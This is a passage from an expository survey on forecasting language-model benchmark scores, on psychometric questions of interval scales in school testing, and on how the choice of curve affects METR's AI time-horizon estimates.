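$$H + (1-H)\,a.$$

Van Adrichem and colleagues prove that hints cannot improve a forecast if their effect depends only on a model's accuracy without hints. Such hints only rescale the score, as a logit does, so all models that score zero without hints still get identical scores with them, however large H is. To be useful, hints must make models with the same score without hints perform differently.

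### How often scaling is regular

These successes come from selected benchmarks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39 per cent). On the other 28, accuracy fell with scale, changed direction, fluctuated heavily, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

The 39 per cent includes only tasks that met Lourie and colleagues' test of predictability, which was that accuracy be close to a straight line in a simple transformation of the loss on ordinary text. A breakthrough that follows a sigmoid fails this test, although hints might still make it predictable. Some irregularity also comes from the range of models. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, showed no trend in one collection of models but a clearer trend in another that covered a wider range of losses.

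Their evidence on changes of set-up is harder to answer. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy changed direction with scale in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which had a different number of answer options and differed in other ways. Results also depended on the text used to measure loss. On the conversation test CoQA, models trained on RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when the researchers measured loss on C4, but later when they measured it on computer code.

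Forecasting from compute avoids having to choose a text for measuring loss, but the forecast still depends on the training data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on C4 alone, the power law still fitted eight general benchmarks well, while scores on maths and code stayed at chance. Their 2-point error therefore applies to larger models built to the same recipe. Lourie and colleagues accept that better techniques may make such forecasts routine, but in their later *Small-Scale Experiments* they still conclude that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity without eliminating it.

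### Curves that agree in the middle

Researchers have tried three kinds of curve for these forecasts: the sigmoid, which is a straight line when the logit of accuracy is plotted against log compute; the power law in log accuracy; and the broken power law, which joins two power laws with a smooth bend. Krajewski and colleagues tested a broken power law with six adjustable constants, which can be set to make it a sigmoid with any ceiling.

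The table gives one curve of each kind, chosen to pass through 30 per cent at 10²¹ FLOPs and 60 per cent at 10²².

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Sigmoid | Power law in log accuracy | Broken power law with a 75% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 3.4% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| 10²⁰ | 10.9% | 5.9% | 7.5% |
| 10²¹ | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3.2 × 10²¹ | 44.5% | 45.6% | 46.5% |
| 10²² | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
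| 10²³ | 84.0% | 80.5% | 72.0% |
| 10²⁵ | 98.5% | 96.2% | 74.9% |

Between the two fixed points, the curves differ by at most about two percentage points. A test of 500 questions has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points there, so it could not distinguish them. Data from this range therefore can't show which curve is right outside it, where the predictions diverge widely. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs the sigmoid is 27 times as high as the power law, and at 10²⁵ one curve is close to 100% accuracy while another has leveled off at 75%.

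A curve that fits more closely does not always forecast better. In Krajewski and colleagues' comparison, the broken power law matched the fitted runs more closely than the simple one but forecast the larger models slightly less well. In their main test, each was better on six of the twelve benchmarks. The best curve can also differ between the harder and easier questions of one exam. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* compares ways of extrapolating accuracy over the training of OLMo-3-7B. It reports that on the hard science questions of ARC-Challenge, an exponential function of the loss was off by 13 points and a sigmoid by 7. On the easier questions, the exponential was off by 0.1 points and the sigmoid by 3.6.

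A clear example of a misjudged accuracy ceiling comes from reinforcement learning. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems for 100,000 GPU-hours and fitted curves to the results from 1,500 to 50,000 hours. An ordinary power law with an adjustable ceiling put that ceiling at 100 per cent, while a sigmoid put it at 64.5 per cent. The model levelled off near 65 per cent. When Khatri and colleagues started the fit at 5,000 hours, the power law's ceiling fell to 74 per cent and the sigmoid's stayed the same.

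This doesn't show that the sigmoid is right for pretraining, where the data cover a different part of the curve. Khatri and colleagues' sigmoid and power law have the same shape at high compute. But the power law could not also match the early part of the run, and fitting it to both parts distorted its ceiling. A forecast of the upper end of the curve can therefore depend on the formula's shape at the lower end.

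A fitted ceiling may also reflect the models more than the task. Schaeffer and colleagues' curve for single attempts at GSM8K includes a constant of about 2 that more compute does not reduce. This caps accuracy at e⁻², or about 14 per cent, for models trained like Pythia. GPT-4 scored 92 per cent on GSM8K, though its training included some of the benchmark's practice problems.

### Sudden but predictable

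The Delphi result separates two claims that the word "emergence" combines, that a gain is sudden and that it can't be forecast from smaller models. The gain on GSM8K is still sudden on an ordinary chart, and van Adrichem and colleagues include the flat stretch in their formula. Yet results from small models tested with hints were enough to forecast the gain. Whether it counts as emergent under Wei and colleagues' definition therefore depends on which measurements the forecaster is allowed to use.

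This comes close to the evidence that Wei found missing in 2023, a smooth measurement on small models that predicts a jump in exact match. It refutes the general claim that nobody can forecast such jumps. It is weaker evidence that developers can now forecast them routinely, because the target model already existed when the researchers tested their method. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 was a stricter test in that respect, but it covered only problems that the small models could already sometimes solve.

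All these methods also require someone to choose the task beforehand, so none can predict an ability that nobody has thought to test. Using hints requires a worked solution, and repeated sampling requires a program that can recognise success. The methods forecast averages, but the answer to a single question can remain erratic even when the average is regular.

For a safety evaluator, the size of the forecast error matters as much as the trend. A forecast that misses by 3 percentage points is good when the true score is 26 per cent, but it is too imprecise to show whether a model will succeed at a dangerous task once in a thousand attempts or once in thirty.

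## School test scores and the conditions for an interval scale

A scale can give good forecasts without measuring ability in equal steps. Educational testers have argued about equal steps for decades because schools want to know how much pupils learn in a year, as well as who is ahead. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales into four levels by how freely a user can change the numbers without losing information.

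| Level | What the numbers record | Permitted change | Example | Statistics that become meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any relabelling | Football shirts | Counts, most common value |
| Ordinal | Order | Any increasing function | Hardness of minerals | Median, percentiles |
| Interval | Equal differences | Multiply by a positive constant, add a constant | Celsius | Mean, standard deviation |
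| Ratio | Equal ratios | Multiply by a positive constant | Length | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |

Stevens thought most scales in psychology were ordinal. Psychologists averaged the scores anyway, and he saw no point in forbidding it, but he warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. The steps in a count of right answers are unequal whenever questions differ in difficulty. Item response theory is meant to solve this by estimating pupils' abilities and questions' difficulties together.

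### The Rasch model

The simplest such model comes from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. Pupil i has ability θᵢ, question j has difficulty δⱼ, and the chance P of a right answer follows

$$\text{logit}(P_{ij}) = \theta_i - \delta_j.$$

If a pupil's ability rises by 1, the log-odds of success rise by 1 on every question. The chance of success rises from 10 to 23 per cent on a hard question, from 50 to 73 on a medium one and from 90 to 96 on an easy one. These gains differ in percentage points, but each multiplies the odds by 2.72. Subtracting one pupil's log-odds from another's on the same question cancels the question's difficulty, so the difference between two pupils is the same on every question.

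Adding the same constant to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction, so the zero is a convention. Testers usually set it at the average ability of the pupils used to calibrate the test, according to *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026). A pupil with no chance of answering any question correctly would be at minus infinity, so the scale has no usable true zero, and it can't show that one pupil is "twice as able" as another.

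So far the argument is circular. Equal steps in θ add equal log-odds because Rasch wrote the model in log-odds, and a model written in probits would make different steps equal. Additive conjoint measurement, which Luce and Tukey published in 1964, avoids this circularity by starting from orderings alone.

### Equal steps from orderings

Pupils' abilities can't be added the way lengths can, by laying rods end to end, so conjoint measurement compares differences in ability with differences in question difficulty. Suppose Ben has the same chance of answering a hard question correctly as Ann has on an easy one, and Cat has the same chance on the hard question as Ben has on the easy one. The steps in ability from Ann to Ben and from Ben to Cat each exactly offset the step in difficulty from the easy question to the hard one. The two steps in ability are equal in that sense, whatever the chances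 are. Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, explains how counting such steps builds a scale, with only the zero and the unit left to choose.

This works only if every other pair of questions leads to the same conclusion. One requirement is independence, which means that a pupil who does better than another on one question does better on all of them, and a question that is harder for one pupil is harder for everyone. Another is double cancellation, which can fail even when independence holds, as in these invented success rates.

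| | Hard question | Middling question | Easy question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Ben | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Cat | 60% | 65% | 80% |

Ann does better on the medium question than Ben does on the hard one (30 per cent against 20). If an additive scale fits these results, the gap in difficulty between the hard and medium questions must be larger than the gap in ability between Ann and Ben. Ben does better on the easy question than Cat does on the medium one (70 against 65), so the gap between the medium and easy questions must also be larger than the gap between Ben and Cat. Added together, these gaps imply that Ann should do better on the easy question than Cat does on the hard one. But Ann gets 50 per cent and Cat gets 60, so no additive scale fits. A logit, probit or log-log transform can't produce one, because the argument uses only the order of the percentages, which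 these transforms preserve.

When the conditions hold, and there are enough pupils and questions, the choice of transform is no longer arbitrary. Suppose two questions are 2 logits apart. A pupil with a 50 per cent chance on the easier question has a 12 per cent chance on the harder one, and a pupil with a 98 per cent chance on the easier has 88 per cent on the harder. In probits those gaps are 1.18 and 0.92, so abilities and difficulties that add up in logits don't add up in probits. The old dispute between the two curves can therefore be settled in principle, but this takes success rates for many combinations of pupil and question, not just a total score for each pupil.

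Perline, Wright and Wainer, in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, tried this on nine yes/no facts about 490 released prisoners, such as whether they had recently held a job. One program fitted the Rasch model, and another searched for the increasing transform that came closest to making the data additive. The two sets of "ability" estimates correlated at 0.997. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the comparison covered only eight score groups and any two rising series of eight numbers tend to correlate strongly. In a stricter check, six of the nine items changed in relative difficulty from one score group to another, which the Rasch model doesn't allow.

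### Questions that differ in discrimination

Many tests use a model with a discrimination αⱼ for each question:

$$\text{logit}(P_{ij}) = \alpha_j(\theta_i - \delta_j).$$

One unit of ability adds 1 to the log-odds of a correct answer on a question with discrimination 1, and 2 on a question with discrimination 2. Independence also fails, because which question is harder depends on the pupil. If both questions have difficulty 0, a pupil with ability −1 has a 27 per cent chance of answering the first correctly and a 12 per cent chance on the second. For a pupil with ability 1, the chances are 73 and 88 per cent.

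Benjamin Wright, a leading advocate of Rasch's model, concluded that only that model gives an interval scale. Ballou thinks this goes too far, because an extended version of conjoint measurement allows a third factor that multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty. If the data meet the extension's conditions, θ is again an interval scale. But those conditions are more demanding, and guessing on multiple-choice questions adds another complication.

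Robert Mokken's 1971 model makes weaker assumptions. The curve for each question may have any shape, provided that it rises with ability and that no two curves cross. *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (Michell, 2008) explains that this is enough to rank pupils and to rank questions, but not to measure the distances between them. A ranking is sufficient for selecting the best twenty applicants.

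### Lord's and Michell's objections

Frederic Lord, one of the founders of item response theory, pointed out that the data can't single out θ. Anyone can replace it with an increasing function of itself and redraw the curves to match, and every predicted chance of success stays the same. Lord (1974), in *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory*, had a practical reason to do so. In six sets of test data, harder questions tended to have higher discrimination, and a change of scale could remove this awkward pattern. Ballou reproduces one such scale, which is proportional to

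$$\omega = -0.27 + 1.1694\,\theta + 0.2252\,\theta^2 + 0.0286\,\theta^3.$$

Going from −2 to −1 on the old scale adds 0.69 to ω, while going from 1 to 2 adds 2.05, about three times as much. Lord saw no firm reason to prefer either scale.

Ballou replies that ω preserves the order of the pupils but loses the trade-offs. If the steps from Ann to Ben and from Ben to Cat each offset the difference in difficulty between the same two questions, θ shows the steps as equal and ω doesn't. This answers Lord only if people want a measure of ability to record those trade-offs, and Ballou gives an example in which they may not. In the example, a factory's output is the share of time a worker is working multiplied by the share of time the machine is running. A measurement theorist who sees only the output takes logarithms and gets an interval scale on which workers who are busy 20, 40 and 80 per cent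 of the time are equally spaced. An engineer with a stopwatch finds gaps of 20 and 40 points, which are also on an interval scale, but of a different property of the same workers.

Michell makes the more basic objection that nobody has shown ability is a quantity at all. Its levels may be ordered, like ranks in an army, without having distances between them. He calls psychometrics pathological because its practitioners assume a quantity without testing or acknowledging the assumption. He also points to a paradox in the Rasch model. If testers could remove every slip, distraction and lucky guess, each pupil would answer every question up to a certain difficulty correctly and none beyond it. These observations would be better, but they would reveal only order, because the distances in the model come from how often pupils miss questions they usually get right.

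Borsboom and Mellenbergh answered an earlier version of this critique in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological* (2004). They regard the Rasch model as additive conjoint measurement with chance added, and note that researchers routinely test such models and reject those that fit badly. These tests can check the assumption that ability is a quantity only together with the assumptions that a single ability is at work and that the curves have the right shape, but scientists can rarely test a hypothesis on its own. Michell doesn't find good fit convincing, because test makers discard the questions that fit badly. He would want a theory of what makes one question demand, say, exactly twice the ability of another, and no such theory exists.

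Sijtsma and Emons (2013), in *Separating models, ideas, and data to avoid a paradox*, deny that the paradox exists, while *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics* (2014) argues that it is genuine. There is more agreement that fitting a Rasch model doesn't automatically establish a conjoint scale. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008), a reply from the defenders' side, accepts this. Ballou adds that pupils answer too few questions for statistical tests to catch moderate violations.

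### Tests for successive grades

To follow pupils over several years, testers join the tests for different grades into one scale. Tests for neighbouring grades share some questions. If those questions have an average difficulty of 0.8 on the third-grade scale and −0.5 on the fourth-grade scale, adding 1.3 to every fourth-grade number puts it on the third-grade scale. Repeating this links second grade to ninth, though errors can build up with each link.

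The table gives average gains from one grade to the next on two American tests that Ballou examines, the 1981 Comprehensive Test of Basic Skills (CTBS) and the 2005 Northwest Evaluation Association (NWEA) tests. Their units differ, so only the pattern within each column matters.

| Grades | CTBS reading | NWEA reading | NWEA maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 43 | 14.7 | 14.0 |
| 3 to 4 | 30 | 9.5 | 10.9 |
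| 4 to 5 | 26 | 6.9 | 8.5 |
| 5 to 6 | 19 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| 6 to 7 | 14 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| 7 to 8 | 13 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 8 to 9 | 17 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

Linking errors can't explain the NWEA figures, because a computer picks every pupil's questions from one large bank. Either pupils learn less in each successive year or the scale compresses differences at its upper end. On the NWEA reading scale, ninth-graders' scores vary slightly less than second-graders' (standard deviations of 15.3 and 16.2 points). Ballou finds that hard to reconcile with what most people mean by reading ability.

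He also asked 108 staff and students at a school of education to compare two pupils who each get two of seven maths questions right. One pupil's questions are simple sums and charts, and the other's cover polynomials, percentages and solid geometry. The respondents had to say which pupil must learn more mathematics to get all seven right. On the Rasch scale both need the same gain, and 15 people chose that answer. Forty-seven chose the pupil with the harder questions, 13 chose the pupil with the easier ones, and 33 said the question had no definite answer. The survey was informal, and some respondents were thinking of study time, but it is reasonable to want a scale of learning to reflect study time.

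### Pupils' gains and teachers' rankings

Suppose Dina's test score rises from 400 to 440 in a year, a gain of 40 points, and Emil's rises from 600 to 630, a gain of 30. Squaring every score and dividing by 1,000 keeps the four scores in the same order but stretches the top of the scale. Dina then goes from 160 to 193.6, a gain of 33.6, and Emil goes from 360 to 396.9, a larger gain of 36.9.

Some American school systems judge teachers by value-added measures, which estimate a teacher's contribution from their pupils' progress. A teacher with many pupils like Emil would do better on the stretched scale. Ballou tested how much this could matter with the maths scores of 98,760 pupils in a southern state. He looked for a scale on which the median pupil gains equally in every grade, and a gently curved quadratic function came very close. To keep the same place between second and third grade,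 a pupil at the 90th percentile needs 0.95 times as much growth as one at the 10th on the original scale, but 7.9 times as much on the new one. Between seventh and eighth grade, the ratio rises from 1.1 on the original scale to 2.4 on the new one.

He then ranked 237 fifth-grade teachers using a conventional regression on scores and, separately, a method that used only the order of scores. The second method counted how often a teacher's pupils outscored pupils elsewhere who had done about equally well the year before. Of the 59 teachers in the top quarter on one measure, 12 dropped out of it on the other, and three teachers moved between the top and bottom quarters. Not all of these changes are due to the scale, because counting pairs rewards modest gains by many pupils more than large gains by a few. *The Sensitivity of Value-Added Estimates to Test Scoring Decisions* (2025) better isolates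 the effect of scoring, because it keeps the pupils and questions the same. Across 18 datasets, value-added estimates often changed a great deal with the scoring method, even though the different scores were highly correlated.

### The black-white gap in the first school years

Fryer and Levitt reported in 2004 and 2006 that the gap in test scores between black and white American children was modest when they entered kindergarten and then widened quickly. Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, asked how much of the widening depends on the scale. They used reading scores from two national surveys. The Early Childhood Longitudinal Study (ECLS-K) follows pupils who entered kindergarten in 1998–99, and the CNLSY follows the children of women who had taken part in an earlier survey of young people. For each test, they searched for the order-preserving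 transforms that made the gap grow least and most from kindergarten to third grade. They also found the transform that made early scores correlate best with scores on another test taken at a different age.

The gaps below are differences between average scores, in standard deviations of all pupils' scores in that grade.

| Test and time | Original scale | Least growth | Most growth | Best correlation |
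|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLS-K, start of kindergarten | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| ECLS-K, end of first grade | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| ECLS-K, end of third grade | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| CNLSY, kindergarten | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| CNLSY, first grade | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| CNLSY, third grade | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

Depending on the transform, the gap grows by 0.05 to 0.64 in the ECLS-K, and in the CNLSY the change ranges from a fall of 0.18 to a rise of 0.58. The range is so wide partly because kindergarten and third-grade scores barely overlap. About 95 per cent of the ECLS-K children entered kindergarten with scores below the lowest third-grade score, so a transform can stretch the two sets of scores almost separately.

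The extreme scales are odd, with most children bunched together and a few far away. The best-correlation scales are harder to dismiss. On them, the ECLS-K gap grows only after first grade, and the CNLSY gap shrinks slightly, though 18 per cent of the third-graders scored above every kindergartner, in a range where there were no data for fitting the scale. Bond and Lang also gave each ECLS-K child the score that a child of the same rank had received at kindergarten entry. This fixes the spacing of scores, so only changes in rank can affect the gap. The gap was 0.40 at entry, 0.44 at the end of first grade and 0.62 at the end of third, so black pupils fell in rank, mostly after first grade.

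In *The Black–White Education Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, Bond and Lang (2018) replaced each test score with the average amount of education that children with that score eventually completed. After correcting for measurement error, they found no racial component in how the gap changed over the first eight years of school, and socioeconomic differences explained most or all of the gap itself. This scale has a unit that people can interpret, but it measures expected schooling. In their earlier paper, they note that tying scores to wages would give one scale and tying them to the logarithm of wages another. Choosing between these requires a judgement about welfare, because a rise from $20,000 to $40,000 equals a rise from $40,000 to $60,000 on the wage scale, but a rise from $40,000 to $80,000 on the logarithmic scale.

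### Comparisons that survive any order-preserving change

Any increasing transform preserves the order of pupils' scores, so it also preserves ranks, percentiles and which pupil is the median. Ballou ranked teachers using the share of pairs in which a pupil from one class outscores a pupil from another, which is also unchanged because it depends only on order.

If one class has at least as large a share of pupils above every possible score as another, its average can't be lower on any increasing scale. If neither class meets this condition, an increasing transform can reverse the order of their averages, just as taking logits question by question can reverse the order of two models.

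When the range of one gain contains the range of another, the first gain is larger on every increasing scale. Dina's rise from 400 to 440, for example, is larger than a rise from 410 to 430. When neither range contains the other, as with Dina's and Emil's gains, a suitable increasing transform can make either gain larger.

Conclusions about changes in the gap between two groups are the least secure, even if nobody's rank changes. Bond and Lang imagine a test with four levels, a, b, c and d, from lowest to highest. Two black pupils score a and c, and two white pupils score b and c. A year later everyone has moved up one level, so the black pupils score b and d and the white pupils score c and d. The groups' percentiles are unchanged, but the difference between their averages was half the distance from a to b in the first year and is half the distance from b to c in the second. Whether the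 gap grew depends on which of those steps is larger, which can't be determined from the order of the scores.

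## METR's time horizons and the choice of curve

School tests have no natural unit, so testers build one from right and wrong answers. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, uses human working time instead. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The calculation ignores how long the model takes, so a one-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for an hour.

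### From timed tasks to a horizon

Most outside analyses use a set of 228 tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The shortest tasks take about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that people typically make about four attempts at each task, and that METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate.

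Each model usually attempts each task eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

$$\text{logit}(p) = a - b\,\log_2 t,$$

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time. An even chance has a logit of 0, so the horizon h satisfies log₂ h = a/b. If b is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, each doubling of a task's length halves the odds of success. A model with a horizon of 60 minutes then has a 67 per cent chance on a half-hour task and a 33 per cent chance on a two-hour one.

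In March 2025 the longest horizon was 59 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and METR put the doubling time at about seven months. METR's latest figures, from November 2026, show horizons on its largely software tasks doubling about every 3.6 months and public models reaching up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Whether progress itself sped up is disputed. The trend doesn't extend to every kind of work. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

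The estimated horizon of a single model is very uncertain when the model nears the end of the task set. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours on the 228 tasks, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Estimates of the growth rate are steadier. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variant. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend up or down on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. The slope would change if the error grew with task difficulty, which could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers. ErnestScribbler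 had no data to test this.

### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks and 26 models. They started from a version of the formula in which all models share one slope, because it had predicted unseen results better than METR's separate slopes. Then they replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve made of short polynomial pieces joined smoothly:

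$$\text{logit}(p_j) = \alpha_j - \beta\, f(\log_2 t).$$

Here αⱼ is the ability of model j, and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. The curve f cannot decrease, and it is the same for every model. METR had earlier fitted a separate spline to each model, but this did not improve accuracy.

Nguyen and Fithian also fitted an item response model, close to the Rasch model, in which each task has its own difficulty. Difficulties scatter around f, and related tasks share part of their deviation. The model also allows for repeated runs tending to have the same outcome. If runs were independent, about 60 per cent of the sets of runs by one AI model on one task would be all successes or all failures, but the observed figure was 83 per cent.

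Nguyen and Fithian compared the methods by dividing the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicting each group from the other four. They used log-likelihood, the Brier score and two scores that assess the horizons directly. The score for the 50 per cent horizon penalises a failure on a task shorter than the horizon as much as a success on a longer one, while the score for the 80 per cent horizon penalises the failure four times as heavily. Both new methods beat the straight line in all twelve combinations of the four scores and three ways of weighting the tasks. These comparisons overlap heavily because they use the same runs, and for most individual models the difference was too small to be certain.

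The fitted curve is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Tasks that take people half an hour are therefore, on average, only a little harder for AI than three-minute tasks. If each doubling of length lowers the logit by 0.6 outside the flat stretch and by 0.15 inside it, going from a 30-minute horizon to a 5-hour one requires raising the success rate on 5-hour tasks from 12 per cent to 50. Going from 3 minutes to 30 requires raising the success rate on 30-minute tasks from only 38 per cent to 50. Both steps multiply the horizon by ten and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

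Horizons are also unstable where the curve is flat, because a slight gain in ability moves the 50 per cent point a long way. The new estimates differ most from METR's for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era, and some fall outside METR's 95 per cent intervals. For the strongest models, the three methods give nearly the same horizons, so the correction changes the earlier part of the trend more than the recent part.

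Nguyen and Fithian then plotted the abilities αⱼ without converting them into minutes. After they multiplied the abilities by one constant and added another, the result almost reproduced METR's plot. The rescaled abilities matched the logarithms of METR's horizons with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is perfect. This match was visibly closer than the match with the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own item response model. They chose the two constants to make the fit as close as possible, but this kind of rescaling can't turn a curve into a straight line.

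The algebra explains the coincidence. A model has an even chance on a task when βf(log₂ t) = αⱼ, so

$$\log_2 h_j = f^{-1}(\alpha_j/\beta).$$

METR's straight line leaves out f⁻¹ and gives αⱼ/β directly. A model's estimated ability depends on its results on all the tasks, and f is close to straight over most of their range, so both methods give nearly the same αⱼ/β. METR's chart therefore shows something very close to ability in log-odds on an axis labelled in minutes, and the labels between 2 and 30 minutes are misleading.

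This means that equal distances on the chart represent roughly equal gains in the log-odds of success on any task in the set, which is what equal steps mean in the Rasch model. But Nguyen and Fithian kept the logit in all their methods, so their results can't show that log-odds are the right units.

### A constant rate of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a curve with one adjustable number instead of two. If a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time, its success rate halves with every additional horizon's length of work:

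$$p = 2^{-t/h}.$$

On Ord's curve, a model with a 50 per cent chance of finishing one day's work has a 25 per cent chance of finishing two days' work. The chances multiply over minutes as they do over tokens in the formula for GPT-3's sums, so Ord's curve is also straight on the log-log scale, with a slope of −1 against log t. METR's curve is straight on the logit scale, so choosing between the two curves means choosing a link function.

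With a horizon of 60 minutes, Ord's curve puts the 80 per cent horizon at 60 × log₂(1/0.8), or about 19 minutes. To get the logistic answer, it helps to write METR's curve as METR (2026) does in a note on modelling choices:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}, \qquad t_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

METR's horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 59 minutes at 50 per cent and 15 minutes at 80 per cent, imply a slope β of about 1, where β is METR's slope b divided by the natural logarithm of 2. With a slope of 1, a 50 per cent horizon of 60 minutes gives an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao (2026) estimated slopes of 1.068 for OpenAI's o3 and 1.110 for GPT-5 from METR's older data. With the same 60-minute horizon, those slopes would give 80 per cent horizons of 16 and 17 minutes.

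The curves differ much more on long tasks. The table uses a 60-minute horizon and adds a Weibull curve, which replaces t/h in Ord's formula with (t/h)^κ, where the shape parameter κ is 0.7.

| Human time | Constant failure rate | Logistic, slope 1 | Weibull, shape 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.9% | 98.4% | 96.1% |
| 15 minutes | 84.1% | 80.0% | 76.9% |
| 1 hour | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
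| 4 hours | 6.3% | 20.0% | 16.1% |
| 16 hours | 0.002% | 5.9% | 0.8% |

Ord fitted the constant-rate curve to six models on METR's chart and judged that it fit about as well as the logistic curve overall, better for some models and worse for others. He preferred it because it was simpler. In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Fergus Hamilton. Zhao reports that Hamilton fitted Weibull curves and found shape parameters between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. A shape parameter below 1 means that the rate of failure seems to fall as tasks get longer. Models then do worse than Ord's first curve predicts on tasks shorter than their horizon, and better on longer ones.

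METR's note compares how well different curves predict results on families of tasks left out of the fit. The logistic curve with one slope for all models did best, and the Weibull curve did about as well as the usual logistic curve with separate slopes. METR did not include Ord's constant-rate curve, but it looks clearly wrong for Opus 4.6. It would put the 80 per cent horizon at nearly 4 hours, whereas METR's logistic fit gives about 70 minutes, and the alternatives METR considered reasonable at most double that. The logistic curve therefore fits better than Ord's, but the improvement seems to come from letting the slope vary. The Weibull curve also has a variable slope and, like Ord's, is straight on the log-log scale, so the data don't favour the logit over the log-log.

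The note also reports an odd result for Opus 4.6, whose 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 when METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower. If there are few long tasks to constrain the fit, a shallower curve reaches 50 per cent at a longer task length. Removing the failures makes the curve steeper, which shortens the 50 per cent horizon and nearly doubles the 80 per cent one.

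Across the curves METR tried, Opus 4.6's 50 per cent horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80 per cent horizon by a factor of 2. The shared slope that predicted best gave a 50 per cent horizon of about 8.4 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of about 1.6 hours. The choice of tasks matters at least as much as the choice of curve. Excluding METR's public tasks cut the 50 per cent horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did very well on a handful of public AI research tasks.

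### Averages that hide the rate within a task

A better fit for the logistic curve doesn't refute a constant failure rate within each task. Suppose every task has a constant rate λ, but the rates differ between tasks and follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. The average success rate on tasks of length t is then

$$\int_0^\infty h e^{-h\lambda}\, e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{1}{1+t/h},$$

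which is exactly METR's logistic curve with a slope of 1. Tasks with high failure rates drag down the average quickly, and the successes that remain on long tasks come mostly from tasks with low rates. The overall rate seems to fall although no single task's rate changes. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that a mixture of constant rates can produce any logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less, and that rates which rise during a task can produce the same curves. The decline that Hamilton and Ord inferred from the curves may therefore not happen within tasks at all.

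Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. On tasks as long as the horizon, a model succeeds half the time on average. If all such tasks were equally hard, two independent runs of the same task would both succeed 25 per cent of the time. Under the exponential mixture, both would succeed 33 per cent of the time, and if the model always solved half the tasks and never solved the others, 50 per cent. Zhao's method uses this agreement between runs. In METR's older 170-task data, runs of the five leading models agreed more than constant or falling failure rates would allow, assuming a logistic curve and runs that are independent once the task is fixed. In the 228-task data, the result depended on whether METR had timed people or estimated the human times.

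One possible explanation is that errors compound, so that failure becomes more likely as a model gets further into a task. Zhao points out that difficulty for AI might instead grow faster than the time a task takes humans. METR never observes the same task at several lengths, so deciding between these explanations would require experiments that stop the same task at different points.

### Six points per doubling

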